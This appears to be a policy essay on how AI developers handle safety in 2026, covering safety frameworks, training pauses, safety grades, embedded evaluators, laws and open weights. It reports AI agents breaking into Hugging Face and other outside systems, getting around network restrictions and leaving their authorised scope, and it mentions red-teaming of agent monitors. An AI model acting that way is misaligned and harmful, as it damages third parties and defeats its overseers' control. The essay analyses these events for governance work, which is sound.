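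By Coggins and colleagues' count, OpenAI gave priority to testing in only three of the 24 categories. The framework provides for regular tests of whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the development of better AI. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards for the most dangerous models, but OpenAI's chief executive appoints the group's members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework does not guarantee any precaution.

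The point about the chief executive is the strongest, because it rests on OpenAI's own wording. If one person can waive a safeguard, the safeguard depends on that person's judgement when a launch is due.

Their other points are weaker. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they stress that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could pass that test, so failing it doesn't distinguish OpenAI from a more careful company. They also argue that the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because these had made no difference in practice, which is closer to allowing such releases than encouraging them. They also describe Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a leader of the board's safety committee, although he had left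 it in September 2024.

Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a single company's document. They did not set out to measure what OpenAI does, and a company can do more than its rules require. For example, they mention that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models for deception, although deception was not among the framework's three priorities.

### Promises that slipped

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the deadline in May and published the new version in August, after it had released Grok 4 and apologised for Grok's antisemitic posts. A company that can't publish a document on time may still have good security, but it had chosen this deadline itself.

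Larger developers have kept their frameworks but weakened the commitments in them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to a panel of outside reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to pause. A company that never promised to pause may be less careful than these four, even though it has no such promise to weaken.

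xAI's missed deadline was easy to notice, but some newer promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier developers to commit to the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the AI companies, points out that OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body for the commitment.

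### Safety reports that came after the release

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, that describes the tests they ran and what they found. In 2025, several of these reports came late or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
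| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, explaining that the release was an experiment. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Each company decided for itself which releases needed a report. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, which Google denied.

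If a developer reports its tests only after releasing a model, outsiders can't object to a weak test before the release, and an open-weight model can't be withdrawn afterwards. A late report doesn't mean that the developer skipped the tests, though, and Google said it had tested Gemini before the release.

The rules have become stricter. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required frontier developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The reports have also become longer. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, and quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

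The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain details that are alarming or embarrassing for the company, which he takes as a reason to value the reports. But he doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the California law and keeps another for its own use.

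Outside evaluators depend on the company's choices too. The research organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying how fast the company's models were improving. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of it may have been commercially sensitive, but readers of METR's report cannot judge that.

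### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares developers that disclose very different amounts of information. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

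Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, each a C, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth, followed by two Chinese developers, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud. xAI, China's DeepSeek and, in last place, France's Mistral all failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives xAI's score as 0.65 and DeepSeek's as 0.47.

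NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that no company received an A in any area. The reviewers thought all nine were failing on existential safety, which covers how a company would keep control of AI at or above human level. They saw some "constructive attempts" but called the overall effort "entirely inadequate". In the December 2025 edition, all eight companies covered got a D or an F in that area, according to Fortune (2025).

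The low scores are partly due to Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral not answering the survey; three of the four received failing grades. Outsiders have no good reason to assume that a secretive company is more careful than its grade suggests, though it might be. The institute says it contacted Mistral many times.

Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit a developer of open models. The objection is fair for safeguards that only a hosted service can have, such as blocking dangerous requests. But Mistral's tests before release matter more, because it can't undo a misjudged release once the weights are public. The same is true of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also publish weights. Together with Mistral, they are four of the five lowest-ranked companies.

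The Future of Life Institute isn't neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies. It also grades matters that have little to do with accidental release, such as military contracts. As eWEEK points out, the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

The grades are a poor guide to containment, as events soon showed. The institute published the index on 7 July 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Four days later, agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face. Anthropic, which ranked first overall, had not yet discovered that its models had broken into outside systems in January and April. The reviewers could not have known any of this, but they were rewarding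 the amount of testing, and more testing also creates more chances for a test to go wrong.

The index is still useful evidence of a wide gap between developers. Anthropic's score is more than five times DeepSeek's. But the index covers only nine companies and leaves out Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, which also publish strong open-weight models.

### Pauses at OpenAI and a delay at Meta

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It took both steps in response to the attack on Hugging Face and used the time to strengthen its containment and monitoring.

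The second pause was broader. After an agent found a gap in its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By 25 September, it had then announced that it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It ended the pause on 1 October. A company that stops its most important work for even a week makes a real sacrifice, but a week is very little time to find out why agents keep getting around their restrictions.

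On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. This decision is better evidence of care than either training pause, because the company acted on a test result before the public had the model. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

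Withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe inside the company. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model.

Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in mid-September while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down. He was using one company's voluntary delay to argue against an industry-wide one. That argument would be persuasive only if every other developer could be relied on to do the same.

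### What Anthropic held back in November

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026 because the model was skilled at finding security weaknesses. From April, the company gave access only to selected organisations. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches. In August, after discovering its models' break-ins, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

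In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. Amodei still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of "at least six weeks", according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Some news reports mixed up this delay with Anthropic's other measures. The delay is mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how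 well its behaviour fits what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The pause in public releases is a separate measure. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, with no fixed length, and doesn't withdraw models that customers already use. Anthropic had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

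Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though staff may still use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei fears a point at which AI systems build their successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he calls full recursive self-improvement.

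He wants the law to require a much longer wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a government agency could extend. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. He also wants the law to require:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally;
- tests by government agencies or by organisations they license;
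- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee;
- a power to block models whose safeguards don't match their capabilities.

These proposals are stricter than the ones Anthropic recently made in private. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, according to a Politico report of 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on incident reports and outside evaluation. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law, and Amodei's essay leaves states free to go further than federal law in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, but the episode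 is a reason to judge a developer by the bills it supports as well as by its chief executive's essays.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, so it could be commercially expensive.

It may delay dangerous AI only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how long a delay each measure would cause. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that wants a much longer slowdown. The table gives his median estimates for two milestones.

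| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week wait before pretraining causes only two to three days of actual delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the wait, so Anthropic can presumably use better methods when the training run starts. The figures for the waits depend on generous assumptions, such as that developers keep to the waits throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. But even if the figures are somewhat off, the actual delay would still be much shorter than six weeks.

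METR similarly estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have made at the old pace.

The delay is mainly meant to improve security, so it is worth more if Anthropic uses the time well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports that the company is setting up new computing systems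 to protect its weights from theft. These changes could lower Anthropic's yearly chance of an accident long after January, whereas a delay alone only postpones the next model.

### Whether anyone can check a pause

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to the next stage of work, as it would have anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that somebody inside would probably expose it.

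There is some independent evidence that Anthropic really moved the date. In its stock market filing of 26 October, the company told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay presented it to the public.

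The 14-day wait would be harder to check. Outsiders would need to know when training finished, who used the model afterwards and whether their work counted as safety or capabilities research. Much work could count as either, such as using the new model to make training more stable.

Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, including METR, who could in principle check such things. Zvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

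Investors also may not have seen the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. A major stock index was also due to add the company that day, which forces some funds to buy its shares, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the essay. If investors reward restraint, that is good for safety, but it makes a short delay weaker evidence that the company puts caution ahead of profit.

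### What a pause is evidence of

| Developer | What it held back in 2026 | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The model's skill at finding security weaknesses |
| OpenAI | Training for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Several weeks from August | Its own models' break-ins |
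| Meta | A Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its best models | Until 1 October | An agent that got around network restrictions |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve | Classifiers below its own standard |
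| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

In these cases, three companies in a close race held back models or training without waiting for every rival to agree. This contradicts the claim that competition makes restraint impossible.

These pauses are weaker evidence that the companies are careful, particularly when a pause followed an accident. Suppose that 80% of careful developers would pause after a public accident, but so would 60% of careless ones, because customers and politicians would put the same pressure on them. Someone who thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should then be only about 57% confident that it was careful after seeing it pause. Now suppose that, without an accident, 30% of careful developers would pause at some point, but only 5% of careless ones. The same person should then be about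 86% confident. The numbers are invented, but they show why GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos are stronger evidence of care than OpenAI's training pauses. It is less clear which case Anthropic's delay to pretraining fits. Amodei says that no incident prompted it, but it came within months of the company's own break-ins and during intense public criticism.

In every case the developer also decided what to pause, for how long, and when its safeguards were good enough. A careful company might make those decisions well, but OpenAI resumed testing in July without understanding the fault it had repaired, and a company can make the same mistake when ending a pause.

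### The developers that set the risk

Every case in the table involves OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which the Future of Life Institute ranks among its top four companies. Their restraint lowers their own share of the risk but doesn't directly reduce the risk from a developer with failing grades. In the earlier example of ten unequal developers, one careless developer accounted for nearly all of the risk. Low grades don't prove that xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral is as careless as that developer, but the well-documented care of higher-ranked companies doesn't rule it out.

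Amodei argues that good practices spread, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires somebody who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations the other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators gives his argument some support. But OpenAI already ranked just behind Anthropic, and good practices also need to spread to companies ranked much lower. Amodei admits that the approach works best when the careful company is in the lead, which gives that company a reason to keep moving quickly.

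More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also put public pressure on developers by signing an open letter in July 2026, so the pressure did not come from only a few disgruntled people. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signatures are evidence of employees' views rather than their employers' conduct.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has attracted this criticism even though it has the highest grade in the index, perhaps because people who care about safety expected more of it. A developer that never hired such people would face less criticism from within,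 however careless it was.

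## Checks that do not depend on every developer being careful

The developers that slowed down in 2026 were mostly those with the best safety grades, so making the whole industry careful enough requires checks that also work on developers who would rather not be careful. A check can lower the chance that a given developer has an accident (p in the earlier formulas), reduce the number of developers able to build a dangerous system (n), or limit the damage after a release (q).

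### METR's staff inside Anthropic

One way to lower p is to have an independent body, called an outside evaluator, test the developer's models or inspect its safety practices. Evaluators have usually had little time and limited access to the model. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see much more.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute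 in public without revealing the redacted material.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders find faults the company has missed. Before this arrangement, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research. Such findings reduce the risk only if the company fixes the weaknesses, and an evaluator can't force it to.

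METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is a good sign of its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining in the study that the information could help other developers move faster. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason for the redactions is serious, since speeding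 up less careful rivals would add to the total risk, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

Evaluators add a small risk, because secrets could leak from them too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had separately probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's more limited programme

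Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
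- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

The programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects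 to deepen the relationships. Transluce's part is a six-week pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He seems right, and the missing access matters especially for accidents. An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have heard about OpenAI's early warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but one assigned to review a set of alignment tests probably would not have.

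### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic does reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it.

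An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that these arrangements matter a great deal. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported that a factory met the legal limit when it did not. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories instead got a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Several things changed at once, so the funding may not explain the whole effect.

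AI evaluators also lack an equivalent of the pollution meter. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to do well on such tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make definite safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove.

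Cotra's objection is weaker for ordinary accidents. "No model in this test can reach the internet" is a definite claim, and an auditor could have disproved it at Anthropic in an afternoon. At first, audits may therefore help most with the kind of lapse that caused the accidents of 2026, and much less with the misjudged release of a system nobody understands.

### The White House accord and the laws

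In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has had some effect, since OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. But each company decides how much access is enough.

| Measure | In effect from | Main demand | Binding? |
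|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents | Yes |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Tests, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | No |
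| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published frameworks; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 2028 for audits | Audits by outsiders | Yes |

The European Union has the strongest powers of these. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

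The EU rules apply to any developer that offers a model in Europe, including Mistral and the Chinese companies. But the EU would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe, and an order to withdraw an open-weight model would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but they also have the least to lose from an accident.

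Laws written with products in mind can also miss internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such use. The EU's act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, although its code of practice calls for developers to consider risks earlier. In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says that Anthropic's framework for complying with California's law has no binding provisions on internal use.

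Incident reporting has a similar gap, because the state laws set thresholds so high that they leave out nearly every incident so far. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some of their agents' break-ins only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's own policy is now to lean towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain". A law with a much lower threshold could require the same of every developer, and could let companies report near misses in confidence, as American pilots do.

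### Lawsuits and insurance

A court can act without a special AI law. On 16 November 2026 California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about how safely it ran its tests. It wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI pay for its violations.

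No court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says it has investigated openly, strengthened its safeguards and told the organisations affected. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. That last claim is partly true, but it is a weak defence, because if every developer tests models carelessly, the customary level of care is too low.

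A lawsuit can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. But the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*), so even a large state with legal powers may have trouble finding out what happened.

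Liability tends to direct a company's attention to harms with identifiable victims. OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in British Columbia, and eight states have sued it over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. These cases give OpenAI strong reasons to improve how ChatGPT treats users, but weaker reasons to prevent an accident that has never happened. The threat of a lawsuit deters even less when the harm would exceed the company's value, as the $1 trillion example showed.

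Compulsory insurance could make a developer pay for its risk before an accident. Suppose a developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to break even. If better containment lowered the chance to 0.4%, the premium could fall to $2 million, so the developer would save money if the containment cost less than $8 million a year. The insurer would want to inspect the containment before offering the discount.

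Insurance can make companies watch each other, as it does in the American nuclear power industry. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A careful operator can therefore lose money because of a careless one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

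A similar fund for AI would give the richest developers a reason to worry about the least careful one. A law would have to force the careless developer to join, and insurers would have to set prices with very little data. The fund would also run out in a true catastrophe.

### A check that covers nine developers out of ten

Suppose a check cuts the yearly chance of an accident at every developer it covers to a tenth of what it was. The table uses the two groups of ten developers from the earlier example. In one group, every developer has a yearly chance of 1%. In the other, nine have a chance of 0.1% and one has a chance of 10%.

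| What the check covers | Chance of an accident in ten years, equal group | Chance of an accident in ten years, unequal group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63% | 68% |
| Nine developers, but not the careless one | 17% | 65% |
| Nine developers, including the careless one | 17% | 11% |
| All ten | 10% | 10% |

If ten developers are equally careful, a check that covers nine of them provides most of the benefit of covering all ten. If one developer is much less careful than the rest, the same check achieves almost nothing if it misses that developer. A voluntary check is likely to miss the careless developer because those that volunteer tend to be the careful ones.

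The White House accord does somewhat better, since xAI signed it despite its failing grade in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed, and neither signed. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI do not directly affect these three companies, but they could help indirectly by developing methods that a law later applies to all developers.

### Licences and limits on computing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission to train a very capable model. The regulator could refuse any developer that could not show good security. In the unequal group, refusing the careless developer would lower the chance of an accident over ten years from 68% to about 9%, even if the other nine changed nothing.

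The regulator would need to know who is training such a model. Training at the frontier takes a huge number of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, so large projects are hard to hide. Governments already use the amount of computing in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law applies above 10^26.

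A fixed limit on the computing used for training becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs nine times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in two years. The regulator could keep lowering the limit, but the limit would then cover more and more harmless projects. A limit on training also does nothing about model weights that somebody has already published or stolen.

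In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that limits on computing were impossible to enforce. He pointed out that the graphics chips in gaming computers can also train models, and that volunteers could pool them over the internet. A government that wanted to stop this would have to monitor people's personal computers.

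His claim is probably too strong. Volunteers have trained models this way, but the known models have been much smaller than the leading ones of their time, partly because home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. A limit can reduce n without catching everyone. Better methods may eventually let ordinary computers train a dangerous model, which would make a limit much less useful.

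Howard's more serious objection is that a licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology. Established companies would have a strong incentive to influence the board, and newcomers would find it harder to compete. He was responding to a white paper on frontier regulation, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. The accident formula gives a lower risk when there are fewer developers, but it leaves out what those few might do with their power.

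### Why states find it hard to agree

A country's licensing rules cover only developers in that country. If the United States refused a licence to a careless company, the company might move abroad, or a foreign rival might build the same system. An agreement between countries would close this gap, but each would fear that the others were secretly training a better model.

The scope of the 1963 nuclear test ban depended on what countries could check. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. A training run is more like an underground test, because satellites may show a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering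 customers' questions.

Researchers have proposed chips that would record how people use them, so that inspectors could check a training run afterwards. Every major manufacturer would have to take part. Otherwise, developers with something to hide would buy from one that didn't.

A state can instead act alone by denying others the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have still released open-weight models that are only months behind the leaders. The restrictions have therefore not kept the number of developers down, although the gap might have been smaller without them. The restrictions may also make an agreement harder to reach, since China has less reason to trust limits proposed by a country that is trying to hold it back.

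### The case for publishing weights

Howard thinks restriction would make AI more dangerous. He argues that companies can make a general-purpose model safe for the public only by keeping the full model to themselves and offering a limited service, which would give their own staff a far more powerful tool than everyone else has. If AI became as important as its makers expect, a few companies could become more powerful than any state, and others would try to get the model weights through bribery, blackmail or theft.

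He would rather let everybody have the models. Most people would use them to create things or protect each other, and experts in computer security and biological weapons could study the dangers without a company's permission. Open-source software, which anyone may read and change, already runs most websites. Supporters of open-weight models defended them again in an open letter in July 2026.

Part of this case has become stronger since Howard wrote. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence and OpenAI could decide which employees Apollo could talk to, but no company can stop researchers from studying published weights or reporting the results. Customers also keep a model they have downloaded, even if its developer goes bankrupt or a government orders the developer to cut them off.

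But a dangerous ability in a published model is harder to correct than a flaw in open-source software. When programmers find a dangerous flaw in a web server, they publish a correction, and most owners install it because the flaw threatens them. If a published model turns out to be good at designing weapons, a person who wants a weapon will keep the old version. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that China has embraced such models, so they would still exist if American companies stopped publishing weights.

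Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development, because a model can do no harm until somebody uses it. But in the accidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents did their damage during development, when researchers had connected a model to tools to test it. A rule about use could cover this case only if it counted a developer's own tests as use.

The objection to open weights applies mainly to models whose misuse could cause severe harm. Publishing a weaker model gives people the benefits Howard describes at little risk. For a stronger model, a developer could first offer a hosted service, then publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. That would work only if the developer were willing to keep the weights private when the hosted service revealed a serious danger, and if no rival published an equivalent model first.

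### Resilience and its weak point

The remaining kind of check is meant to limit the damage from dangerous systems, on the assumption that some will be released. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt.

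"AI as Normal Technology" points out that a developer often can't recognise misuse, because a request for a convincing email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. An email filter or a web browser is in a better position to stop the fraud, whichever model wrote the message. The paper also argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, since a single flaw could then affect everyone who relies on the same model. It recommends strengthening defences, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports instead.

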